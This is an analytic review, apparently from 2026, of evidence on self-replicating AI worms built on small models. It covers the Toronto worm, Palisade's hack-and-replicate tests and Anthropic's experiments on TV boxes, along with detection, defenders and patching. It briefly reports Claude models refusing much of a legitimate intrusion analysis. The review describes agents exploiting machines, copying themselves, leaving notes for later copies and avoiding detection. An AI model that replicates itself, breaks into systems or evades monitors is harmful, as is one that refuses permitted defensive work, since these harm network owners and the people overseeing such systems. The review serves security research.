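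The harness made a similar difference to actual break-ins in *APT-Agent* (2026). The researchers ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in three harnesses, and in each one it attacked seven vulnerable services ten times each. It succeeded in 19 per cent of runs in one harness, 49 per cent in another and 84 per cent in the researchers' own. The comparison somewhat favours their harness, because the lowest-scoring one normally relies on help from a human expert, and the researchers limited that help to copying, pasting and simple prompts.

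A more automated harness is not necessarily better. Yang and colleagues measured success rates of 3 and 6 per cent for two fully autonomous harnesses, and 31 per cent for an automated version of an older harness.

The amount of memory a harness gives its model may change what the model does. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four older models attack an identical target 100 times each. The two that could see the most of their earlier conversation reused login details from one service on another, a Qwen model in 57 per cent of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49 per cent. The models that could see only their last five exchanges never did so. The models themselves also differed, so memory may not be the whole explanation.

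A good harness can make a small model more dangerous without narrowing its gap with frontier models, because large models gain from harnesses too, as Claude did in the SuperIntel test.

### What extra attempts add

A worm can also compensate for limited skill by trying again. Guan and colleagues describe the Toronto worm's individual exploit attempts as "fundamentally fragile", but its copies could keep returning to difficult machines until an attack worked.

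How much repetition helps depends on why attempts fail. Suppose a model succeeds in 10.7 per cent of attempts on average, the lowest rate in the Fudan test. If it has that chance on every server, 20 independent attempts on each would get it into about 90 per cent of them. If it can always break into the same 10.7 per cent of servers and never into the others, retrying would not help.

On very weak targets, failure seems to be mostly bad luck. With the best harness in *APT-Agent*, GPT-4o broke into each of the seven services in at least seven of ten runs. A worm that failed against such a service should usually succeed within another attempt or two.

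Weaker models seem to reach a limit when they have to write new attacks. Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per flaw instead of two. Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes and then stalled at about 15 flaws, while Mythos Preview was still exploiting new ones well after two hours. Repeated fresh attempts might have helped Opus 4.6 more than the extra time did. Still, the result suggests that stolen computing power is a poor substitute for skill at writing new attacks.

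Extra attempts can be a good substitute for training, at least in planning. When Ginige and colleagues counted the best of five attempts at each plan, GPT-5's score rose from 0.62 to 0.73, matching their trained model's score with one attempt. The trained model improved only to 0.77 with five attempts, so its lead fell from 11 points to 4 over GPT-5 and from 8 points to 2 over Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker would not have the reference answers that the researchers used to pick the best plan, but could try several plans and see which worked.

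### How close the targets come to hardened systems

None of these comparisons used a target that a frontier model had repeatedly attacked and repaired. The Fudan servers, the practice machines and SuperIntel's web applications all contained deliberate flaws. The flaws in *ExploitGym* came from real software, but developers had fixed them all before the researchers included them. Attacks on those flaws would fail against an up-to-date machine, whichever model wrote them.

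On a hardened machine, an attacker would have to rely on flaws that nobody had found and fixed, or on weak passwords and settings. The closest evidence on undiscovered flaws is how often models exploited a flaw other than the one they were given. Mythos Preview did this 69 times, GPT-5.5 did it 90 times and GLM-5.1 did it 7 times. Dahiya and colleagues also found some code that every model misjudged, whether specialised or not. This hints at shared blind spots, but the sample was small and the specialised model was not very small.

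Other researchers have started to use better-defended targets. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that frontier systems placed in simulated company networks can get past some of the defences on individual machines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) comes closer to the situation in dispute because it runs exercises in which one side attacks a system and the other repairs it over repeated rounds.

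The most relevant comparison so far is the *ExploitGym* runs with protections on. With those protections, four large models failed every task they had solved without them, so a small general model would probably fail those tasks too. It is harder to say how a small model trained for attack would do, because the studies of such models tested them on planning, detecting flaws or drafting exploits, not on breaking into a hardened system.

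## What self-spreading prototypes have done

After breaking into a machine, a worm has to copy its files there, install the software they depend on and start a new copy, which must then break into another machine and repeat the process. One mistake can stop the sequence, so a model that is fairly good at every step may still be bad at spreading.

Early tests mostly measured the steps of self-replication separately. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides replication into obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters from where they are stored, installing the model on new computers and keeping it running there. In 2025 they found that five frontier models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although the models completed many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. In a blog post covering seven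 models, AISI added that the models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access. AISI also warned that a model could pass every component task and still fail to replicate from start to finish.

In the same year, researchers at Fudan University reported that AI systems had copied themselves without human help. Those systems already had access to the destination, so they did not have to break in. In 2026, three teams built prototypes that had to spread from machine to machine, and two of the three also had to break in.

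### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues released their worm into a simulated company network of 33 servers, workstations and smaller connected devices, running various versions of Linux and Windows. They had planted at least one weakness in every machine, choosing known flaws, misconfigurations and careless practices from public catalogues of what attackers commonly exploit. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, and gave the worm no help once it had started.

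The worm uses a 2025 model that fits on a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The model is small compared with frontier models but far too large for an ordinary laptop. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after failed attempts, so the team could not rely on its logs. They probed each machine separately to confirm that the worm controlled it and that a new copy was running.

| Stage | Attempts reaching it, all runs | Share of the previous stage | Machines reaching it, average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
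|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack begun | 954 | – | – | – |
| Weakness correctly identified | 785 | 82% | 31.3 | 95% |
| Full control gained | 346 | 44% | 23.1 | 70% |
| New copy running | 306 | 88% | 20.4 | 62% |

Guan and colleagues report that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of machines, but this counts only machines whose weakness it had identified (23.1 out of 31.3). It exploited 70 per cent of the whole network. Their success rate of 44 per cent per attempt excludes attempts in which the worm misjudged the target. Of all 954 attempts, 36 per cent gained full control and 32 per cent ended with a new copy running.

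Exploitation was the weakest step. In two-thirds of the failures at this stage, the worm had identified the right weakness and chosen a suitable technique, but wrote faulty code or misused a tool. In another quarter, it had identified the kind of weakness but could not find exactly where it was. The worm did best against Linux services and worse against web applications and Windows, a difference the researchers attributed partly to the model's training data.

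Newer small models write better code, so a worm with the same harness and a newer model would probably fail less often on a network like this one. But the worm had the most trouble breaking into machines, which hardening makes more difficult, while copying itself to a machine it already controlled was comparatively easy. A repaired machine might have no weakness for the worm to identify, and better code would not help it there.

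The 88 per cent success rate is for the model combined with tools that the researchers wrote. The model kept making errors when it had to install the worm's software unaided, so the tools handled most of the work and the model dealt with whatever went wrong.

### How many attempts offset a low success rate

The worm took over most of the network even though nearly two-thirds of its attempts failed, because it could try again after a failure. If every attempt had a 36 per cent chance of gaining full control, regardless of the machine or earlier attempts, one attempt per machine would capture 36 per cent of them on average. Two would capture 59 per cent, three 74 per cent and five 89 per cent. The worm made about 64 attempts per run, or roughly two per machine.

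Working in parallel lets the worm make more attempts in the same week, though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. When one of ten copies spends a day on a difficult machine, the other nine can keep working on other machines, whereas a lone attacker would make no progress elsewhere. Another copy can also return to the difficult machine later, reason about it afresh, and perhaps find an approach the first copy missed.

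But the real machines were not equally difficult. Guan and colleagues calculated the worm's success rate on each machine and averaged those rates, which gave 52 per cent for known flaws and 55 per cent for the other weaknesses. Both figures are higher than the 44 per cent for all attempts pooled, because an easy machine drops out of the count once it is exploited, while a difficult one can keep adding failures. Repetition worked less well on the difficult machines, and about 13 of the 33 had no running copy of the worm after seven days. Some of those might have been infected in a longer run.

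The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. All the copies in a run together made only about nine attempts a day. The number of infected machines grew roughly in a straight line, then levelled off when mostly difficult machines were left. The total would grow exponentially if every copy kept infecting new machines at a steady rate, but a network of 33 machines may be too small for this to happen before the worm runs short of easy targets.

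### How far the Toronto worm supported itself

An attacker's costs fall to almost nothing only if the worm runs its model on computers it has captured. The main experiment did not fully test whether a worm could do this. Guan and colleagues had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several copies of the network at once, so all the worms sent their queries to a shared pool of GPUs. When a worm captured one of the five machines designated as having a GPU, it launched extra copies of itself, as it would have with the added computing power, but it did not install the model there.

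The team tested installation separately on machines with real GPUs. The worm set up the model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69 per cent). If it had captured GPU machines at the same rate as other machines, and tried to install its model once on each, a typical run would have ended with two or three working GPUs. About 20 copies would have had to share those GPUs and any others the worm had captured elsewhere.

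Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting from one suitable machine could be delayed in this way, and that their spreading times may be optimistic. They argue that the shared pool did not inflate the proportion of machines captured, because a copy that cannot install the model is designed to fall back on one that already works. That argument is reasonable if the worm has unlimited time, but over seven days a shortage of computing power could also have reduced the number of attempts, and so the number of machines captured.

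Besides planting a weakness in every machine, the researchers also helped the worm by letting every machine reach every other and by installing no antivirus software, active firewall or other defence that might have responded to the attack. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, and the worm had no way to identify which, it would have wasted about nine-tenths of its first attempts.

A small-model worm could do better against vulnerable machines than these results show, because some choices in the experiment worked against the worm. It had no means of hiding, was not allowed to use stolen accounts with AI companies, and ran on an unmodified model that was already about a year behind the newest ones. A machine also counted as exploited only if the worm had full administrative control, although a worm can often copy itself with fewer rights.

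The researchers also planted on further machines three flaws that were disclosed after the model's training ended. The worm gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 per cent. Its success ranged from 13 of 27 attempts on one machine to 15 of 17 on another.

This result is better than its overall record, probably because it had more help. For two of the three flaws, a single document of public instructions was enough. Those two flaws let an attacker who already has a foothold gain full control, so they test only part of a break-in. Even so, a model's old training date evidently gives defenders little protection, so they have to rely on installing fixes quickly.

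### Comparing models at the whole sequence

The Toronto experiment used only one model, so it cannot show how much a stronger one would have helped. Palisade Research compared weaker and stronger models in its May 2026 experiment. Each target ran a web application with one of four kinds of planted flaw. The AI agent had to find and exploit the flaw, obtain login details, transfer the files needed to run a copy of a model, and start that copy. The new copy could then attack another machine.

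Qwen 3.6-27B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, tied with GPT-5.4 at 33 per cent, while Opus 4.6 scored 81 per cent. An older Alibaba model, Qwen 3.5-122B, scored only 6 to 19 per cent, although it has more than four times as many parameters. Size is evidently a poor guide to this ability across model generations.

A gap of 48 percentage points can come from a much smaller difference at each step, because every step has to succeed. If replication takes five steps, a model that completes each one 96 per cent of the time will complete all five in about 82 per cent of attempts, while a model that completes each one 80 per cent of the time will do so in only 33 per cent. Opus 4.6 may therefore have been moderately better at each step or much better at one of them, and the overall scores don't show which.

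The same problem makes the tie between GPT-5.4 and the small model hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 outperformed Opus 4.6 in *ExploitGym*, so failures at a later stage, such as transferring or starting the model, may have lowered its score here. The tie is therefore not good evidence that the small model is as good at exploitation.

If its attempts were independent, the small model would have about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, almost the same as Opus 4.6 would have in one. Extra attempts would help much less if the small model handled one kind of flaw well and the other three badly.

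Palisade's set-up favoured the attacker at least as much as Toronto's. The researchers planted flaws that a competent administrator would have fixed, told the agents to replicate, let them run commands without human approval, and gave the target machines GPUs that could run the copied model. The general protections in *ExploitGym* widened the gap between strong and weak models, so the gap on hardened targets could well be larger than Palisade found on these easy ones.

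Even so, models have improved quickly. According to an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, success on this sequence rose within 12 months from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's frontier models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's. Those figures are for frontier models attacking fixed targets, and they would matter less to the dispute if defences improved at the same pace.

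### Running on cheap devices

Both the Toronto worm and Palisade's agents needed powerful GPUs, which are valuable and often well guarded. The argument that AI worms will find little hardware they can take over is strongest for these GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, examined whether AI worms might manage with weaker devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, which are plentiful and often poorly secured.

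Their first experiment tested whether such devices could run a useful model. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, so the researchers compressed the model and split it into 15 parts. The boxes work in sequence, each waiting for the one before it, according to *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 差评. Adding boxes therefore makes room for a larger model but doesn't make it faster.

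The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, which is very slow for an AI worm. If a worm needed 300 queries to attack a machine, in line with the hundreds that the Toronto worm used, and each answer was 500 tokens long, writing the answers alone would take about four and a half days.

Smaller models run much faster on cheap hardware but make more mistakes. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026), who writes about AI security, describes running a 1-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens per second and passed six of eight simple checks. In one of the checks it failed, Saxton listed three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests about any others. When he asked about a garage light that was not on the list, the model produced a command to switch the light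 on.

Saxton tested the model on a single evening with six prompts, but a model that loses track of a list of three devices would probably struggle to keep track of a network. He did not run a 4-billion-parameter version because it would have left too little memory for the computer's normal work.

Zhou and Freeman next tested whether a small model could cope with unfamiliar hardware, a difficult part of replication because different devices need different software and produce different errors. They gave a 9-billion-parameter model nine types of hardware, and it got a language model running on eight. The types ranged from a small hobbyist board to a Mac and a PC with a powerful graphics card, according to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), another Chinese report on the research.

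The small models also improved when they could leave notes for later copies. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that success at the set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones. Other things being equal, that would nearly double the success rate of the whole sequence, because every replication requires this step.

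The notes resemble the technical guidance that the Toronto team supplied to its worm, except that the models wrote them. A worm could therefore get better at installing itself as it spread, without further training, at least on kinds of device that earlier copies had already encountered. Notes about installation would not help it break in through a flaw that had been repaired.

### Spreading between the devices

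For the last experiment, Zhou and Freeman built an isolated network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. 差评 reports that it set up the model on 39 of 40 machines across the five trials.

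No other open-weight model Zhou and Freeman tested completed the whole sequence. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, which is consistent with AISI's warning about RepliBench. According to 爱范儿, the models that can complete the sequence are still too large for the devices, and those that fit are not yet capable enough. Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if past trends continue.

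The worm's score was near-perfect in large part because it did not have to exploit anything. The researchers had set up the devices so that anyone on the network could connect without logging in. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. Most of the Toronto worm's attempts failed at exploitation, the step this test skipped.

Critics have given these simplifications more weight. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the devices required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from *The Register*,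 a technology news site. It also cites Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw the research as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Kurtzer is right that the experiment provides no evidence about exploitation. His point about instructions matters less to this dispute, because anyone who builds an AI worm on purpose will tell it to spread. It would be a serious objection to a claim that models will spread without being told to.

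The missing login is also fairly realistic. In *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Kimwolf, an existing network of hijacked machines, infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. Attackers evidently do not need a frontier model to break into such devices in large numbers. An AI worm would have to compete with conventional malware for them, and its main advantage would be that it could adapt to unfamiliar devices.

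A worm would not gain much computing power from the devices it infects. Stanciuc reports that a network as large as Kimwolf would have about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, or roughly 50,000 devices per chip. Each new copy would probably take a day or more. This supports the forecast that rogue agents will hold only a tiny share of the world's computing power. Derelict's answer, that worms are not competing with frontier models for computing power, also holds, since a worm that controls enough machines can do harm with very little computing power.

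### Whether the copy is as capable as the original

A worm keeps spreading only if its copies can do what the original did. In several of these tests, the model copied a different model instead of itself.

| Test | Model in charge | Model installed on the new machine | Break-in required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, main runs | Single-GPU open-weight model | None, as all copies used a shared pool | Yes | Copies on 62% of machines |
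| Toronto, installation test | The same model | The same model | Not what the test measured | 69% of 32 attempts |
| Palisade, small model | Qwen 3.6-27B | Itself | Yes | 33% of attempts |
| Palisade, best frontier model | Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | Yes | 81% of attempts |
| Anthropic, hardware test | Qwen 3.5-9B | Llama 3.1-8B | No | 8 of 9 hardware types |
| Anthropic, emulated devices | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | Llama 3.1-8B | No | 39 of 40 installations |

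Opus 4.6 could not copy itself because Anthropic does not release its parameters. It installed a Qwen model instead, which would have had to continue the attack with less ability. If that model were as capable as Qwen 3.6-27B and each model made one attempt, Opus 4.6 would have an 81 per cent chance of infecting the first machine, and the Qwen model would then have a 33 per cent chance of infecting a second. The chance of both infections would be about 27 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for a worm that used Qwen 3.6-27B from the start. A frontier model would thus make the first infection more likely, but the small model would determine how fast the worm spread after that.

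The difference is greater in Anthropic's test on emulated devices. The devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the spread from a separate server and installed an 8-billion-parameter model on each device. The test did not require the installed models to infect other devices, and the results for other small models suggest they would have failed. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman's own conclusion that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

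Qwen 3.6-27B's success rate of 33 per cent is the most direct evidence that a small model can replicate. It is lower than the other success rates, but it is the only one for which a small model broke into a machine and installed itself there in a single sequence. The Toronto results suggest that a worm of this kind could persist despite many failures, as long as enough machines remain vulnerable.

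An attacker could avoid the loss of ability by using a stronger model to control every copy, as Zhou and Freeman did with GLM-5.2. A large open-weight model would need a powerful server that stayed online, and a proprietary frontier model would need an account with the company that runs it. Either way, the worm would have a central point that somebody could find and switch off.

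## Detection, removal and the difficulty of staying hidden

A worm that carries its own model has no central server to switch off, so defenders have to find and clean every infected machine. Their chances depend on how visible the worm is and whether anybody is looking.

### What gives an AI worm away

Such a worm is most conspicuous when it copies its model. WannaCry was only a few megabytes, but the largest open-weight model in Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* took up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. At the same precision, an 8-billion-parameter model would take up about 8 gigabytes. Over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection, the large model would take about 16 minutes to copy and the small one about a minute.

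A transfer of a few gigabytes can still stand out on a device that rarely receives large files. *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战，或能自主部署、复制并在智能设备间传播* (张, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest internet providers look for such transfers. They also suggest looking for traffic between devices that don't normally communicate, and for a rise in scanning (probing the network for other machines) and outgoing connections. After confirming an infection, a provider could isolate the device and tell the owner to clean it.

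Running the model keeps a processor busy. A smaller model needs less computation per word, but a worm would run it on weaker hardware, so the processor may stay busy for longer. At the speed Anthropic measured, its 15 TV boxes would have to run for days to attack one machine.

Setting up a new copy also took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's experiment. A smaller model can be copied faster, but the setup can still fail afterwards. Qwen 3.6-27B copied its files to the new machine in 27 attempts, but in 11 of them it never got the copy running. On a real network, each of those failures would leave behind a very large set of unexplained files.

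Using a smaller model doesn't reduce a worm's need to probe other machines and try to break in, and a less capable model fails more often. The Toronto worm made about 64 attempts in a typical week-long run. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of raising an alert (an invented figure), the worm would have only a 4 per cent chance of getting through the week without one (0.95⁶⁴). If the chance per attempt were 1 per cent, it would go unnoticed about half the time.

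A device that installs only the harness avoids the large transfer, but it has to send hundreds of queries to another infected machine for every target. Anthropic's researchers recommend watching for this kind of traffic between devices.

Guan and colleagues found that the Toronto worm left consistent signs, including regular connections on unusual channels, new remote-access keys and the same login details used on several machines. They stress that it left these signs because the prototype did not conceal its activity, and that an attacker could direct the same reasoning towards avoiding detection.

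Defenders therefore cannot rely on a fixed list of signs. Wang Liejun, a security expert at the Chinese company Qi An Xin, told 张 that matching files against known malware will have limited effect, because an AI worm's behaviour keeps changing. He recommends asking why a device keeps scanning the network or is downloading a large model file.

### Doubts about monitored networks

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, thinks Palisade's results would look much less alarming in a company "with even a medium level of monitoring". In Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compares the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly also said a worm would create conspicuous traffic by sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network every time it broke into another machine.

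Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, similarly told Live Science that replicating a full language model is not like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Mythos currently needs too many resources to do it. Wang does not consider the long-term warnings alarmist, but he sees very limited potential for AI worms to spread now and doesn't think they yet call for a serious response.

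O'Reilly's objection about size is much stronger against large models than against small ones. His figure of 100 gigabytes is about right for the largest model that Palisade copied, but a worm built on an 8-billion-parameter model would send less than a tenth of that. His objection that the test environments were weakly defended applies to models of any size.

Palisade's researchers concede that their targets had no intrusion detection, no security software and no limits on repeated requests, but they argue that detection is harder than it sounds. Their agents moved files and set up copies differently from run to run, and large model transfers are routine at companies that work with AI. They add that new copies would appear faster than people could respond, since companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant.

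The argument about routine transfers applies mainly to AI companies and data centres. A hospital that suddenly began running a language model server would have good reason to investigate. The ten-day figure comes from conventional intrusions, in which many attackers try to be quiet, so it is an imperfect comparison. A worm that scans constantly may be noticed sooner, although the Toronto worm needed only about five days to reach half its network.

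Guan and colleagues reply that the missing defences limit how mature their prototype is, but not the kind of threat it represents. This is a fair defence of their claim that AI worms are possible, but it is not evidence that one would last long on a monitored network.

None of the main replication experiments tested whether a worm could hide from an active defender or survive attempts to remove it. Many tests of hacking ability have the same gap. AISI says its simulated networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and models are not penalised for triggering alerts. AISI is now building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

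### Tests with monitoring or defenders in place

AISI has, however, tested frontier models on a real system with its usual monitoring switched on. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, agents started with an ordinary researcher's access to a staging copy of AISI's own platform and tried to reach data that a researcher should not see. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150.

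A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials and unexpected network traffic. The agents' goals did not include staying hidden, so the basic system missed intruders that may not have tried to avoid it. O'Reilly's "medium level of monitoring" would therefore have to mean something better than a basic commercial product.

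*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test against an active opponent. An AI attacker tried to break into simulated networks while AI defenders tried to secure the machines and respond to intrusions. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6 in a hacking harness, and it did not copy itself. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller specialised model that can run on an organisation's own hardware. On two of the networks, the attacker had an hour to capture "flags", planted markers of a successful break-in. On the other two, the researchers counted the machines it fully controlled.

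| Network and defence | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, defender on one | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| 6 machines, all defended | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines, defender on one | 20 of 30 flags | 18–21 | 18–20 |
| 30 machines, all defended | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Military intelligence exercise | 16 machines | 0 | 0 |
| Company network exercise | 11 machines | 45% fewer | 11 |

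Defending every machine stopped the attacker completely on the first two networks, but defending a single machine achieved little because the attacker went around it and still captured 60 to 70 per cent of the flags. The paper's headline result, that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 per cent, excludes these single-machine defences.

The defenders had large advantages. They knew the layout of each network and had its administrative passwords, and in the last two exercises they started 30 minutes before the attacker. On the 30-machine network they won by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which few companies could tolerate for long. Most of the zeros therefore come from machines that the defenders locked down early, and are little evidence of how well an attacker can hide.

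alias2-mini's record as an attacker is equally relevant to the dispute over small models. With no defender present, it captured none of the 164 flags on eight networks, while Opus 4.6 captured 67. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company behind alias2-mini, which gives them an interest in its success as a defender but not in reporting this failure. The result covers only one specialised model in one harness, and a worm built around another model might do better.

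### From an alert to a clean network

A defender can detect an intruder quickly and still fail to remove it. In the company network exercise, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, yet it lost as many machines as if there had been no defender. It failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out of systems it was supposed to protect.

The people defending a system can also miss an intrusion. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a newsletter article, recounts that Hugging Face's AI monitoring connected the signs of the July 2026 intrusion but did not alert the staff on call. It also reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Two of the three organisations had not noticed.

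According to the same account, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is more optimistic. It thinks models released before March 2026 usually set off obvious alerts and would probably be caught, but only by organisations that have strong monitoring and can respond.

Automatic responses would save time but can also do damage. Tech Trenches describes OpenSec, a test in which attackers had planted misleading text in the evidence that AI responders read. GPT-5.2 acted to contain a threat in every case, with a false-positive rate of 82.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5 per cent of cases, with a false-positive rate of 45 per cent. All four models tested identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against harmless activity. If a company let them respond alone, they might disable more working systems than a worm would.

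*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) found a similar trade-off across 134 simulated attacks. The automated agent that best limited the damage from attacks also caused the most disruption through its own defensive actions. Human operators were best at avoiding false alerts.

### What extra computing power buys each side

The LessWrong reply to Derelict predicts that defenders will win, partly because frontier models will have far more computing power than worms. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested whether more computing power helps attack and defence equally. The models had to solve 39 puzzles from hacking competitions to test attack, and answer 31 questions about two intrusions at a fictional company by searching its security logs to test defence. Both tests used the same harness with different tools, and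 each model attempted every puzzle and question three times.

The researchers then calculated how each model would have scored if they had stopped it after spending $0.80 on a task, instead of the full $2.10.

| Model | Attack score, $0.80 → $2.10 | Defence score, $0.80 → $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash (open-weight) | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |

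The extra money brought DeepSeek v4 Flash within eight points of GPT-5.5 at attack but did not improve its defence score. Doubling its defence budget again, to $4.20, led to about 500 more tool calls but raised the score by less than a point. Opus 4.8 had the best defence score with only 603 tool calls, against DeepSeek's 4,450 at the $2.10 budget. Kassianik and colleagues attribute this to how the extra money gets used. An attacker can spend it on exploring and recovering from false starts, while an investigator often spends it on more searches after missing the crucial evidence.

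GPT-5.5 is an exception to this pattern, because it gained more in defence than in attack. Some defence scores also partly reflect memory, because the exercise has been public for years. Without the logs, Opus 4.8 still earned 50 per cent of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55 per cent. Memory accounts for less of Claude Fable 5's score, since the model scored 15 per cent without the logs or other tools and 88 per cent with them.

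*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports a different result on another defensive benchmark. With a looser limit on how many steps a model could take, the best open-weight models matched the best closed ones, and one did so at a small fraction of the cost. The two findings are compatible if extra computing helps a defender that has run out of steps but not one that has overlooked the evidence.

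A worm can use stolen computing power to make more attempts, but a defender cannot always catch up by running a cheap model for longer. The defender needs complete logs, a model that searches well and someone able to act on the findings. This gives frontier models an advantage in defence, as the reply expects, but more because of the quality of their work than the quantity.

GLM 4.7 Flash, a much smaller open-weight model, scored 26 per cent at attack and 38 per cent at defence. The results also do not show that a model small enough for a worm could come close to frontier models with a larger budget.

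AI companies' safety rules can also hinder defenders. Tech Trenches reports that Claude models refused to do much of the analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion, so Hugging Face's staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own hardware.

### Who notices stolen computing power

According to the reply, owners of valuable computing power are likely to notice its theft, which soon becomes expensive. Palisade reports that an A100, a data-centre GPU that can run a 27-billion-parameter model, rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so a month's theft would cost the owner roughly $700 to $1,500. Security staff also catch some unusual behaviour quickly enough to investigate it. For example, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team detected unusual data leaving its research systems in July 2026, which led the team to discover that AI agents under test had acted against real people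 and organisations.

Owners buy GPUs to keep them busy, so a busy GPU is not suspicious in itself. Owners discover stolen GPU time when paying customers' jobs slow down, or when somebody checks a machine that should be idle. None of these studies measured how long this discovery takes. A worm that needs an hour to copy itself could spread to another machine before the owner looked at the monthly figures, but it would lose the first GPU once the owner did.

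Owners of household devices have little chance of noticing an infection. A TV box drawing 5 watts would use about 44 kilowatt-hours in a year of constant work, which is hard to spot on an electricity bill. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, says in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that even a rarely used laptop in a basement could become a "launchpad" for attacks on more interesting targets.

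Internet providers are better placed to notice. A TV box downloading a few gigabytes looks much like one streaming a film, but these boxes normally send very little, so one that sent gigabytes to strangers' devices would stand out. But providers cannot see traffic that stays inside a home, and they would have to decide that looking for infected devices was worth the expense. Existing monitoring seems to leave many infections in place, given that the Kimwolf network contains two million devices.

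For now, most unmonitored machines are too weak to run a capable model, and owners have good reason to monitor the machines that can run one. A worm could use a model on a few hijacked GPUs to direct many infected household devices. Those devices might stay infected for months, but once the GPUs' owners had removed the worm, they could not plan new attacks unless the worm had already captured replacement GPUs.

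## From a flaw found by a frontier model to a fix installed

Hardening aims to spare owners this clean-up by fixing weaknesses before a worm arrives. A frontier model can find a flaw, but finding it doesn't protect anyone by itself. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who have to write and release a fix. The owner of each machine then has to install it. Owners also have to correct unsafe settings. So far, AI has sped up discovery far more than any of the later steps.

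### Finding and confirming flaws

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in all of 2025. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's early update on the programme of that name, reports that Mozilla then found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a later version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

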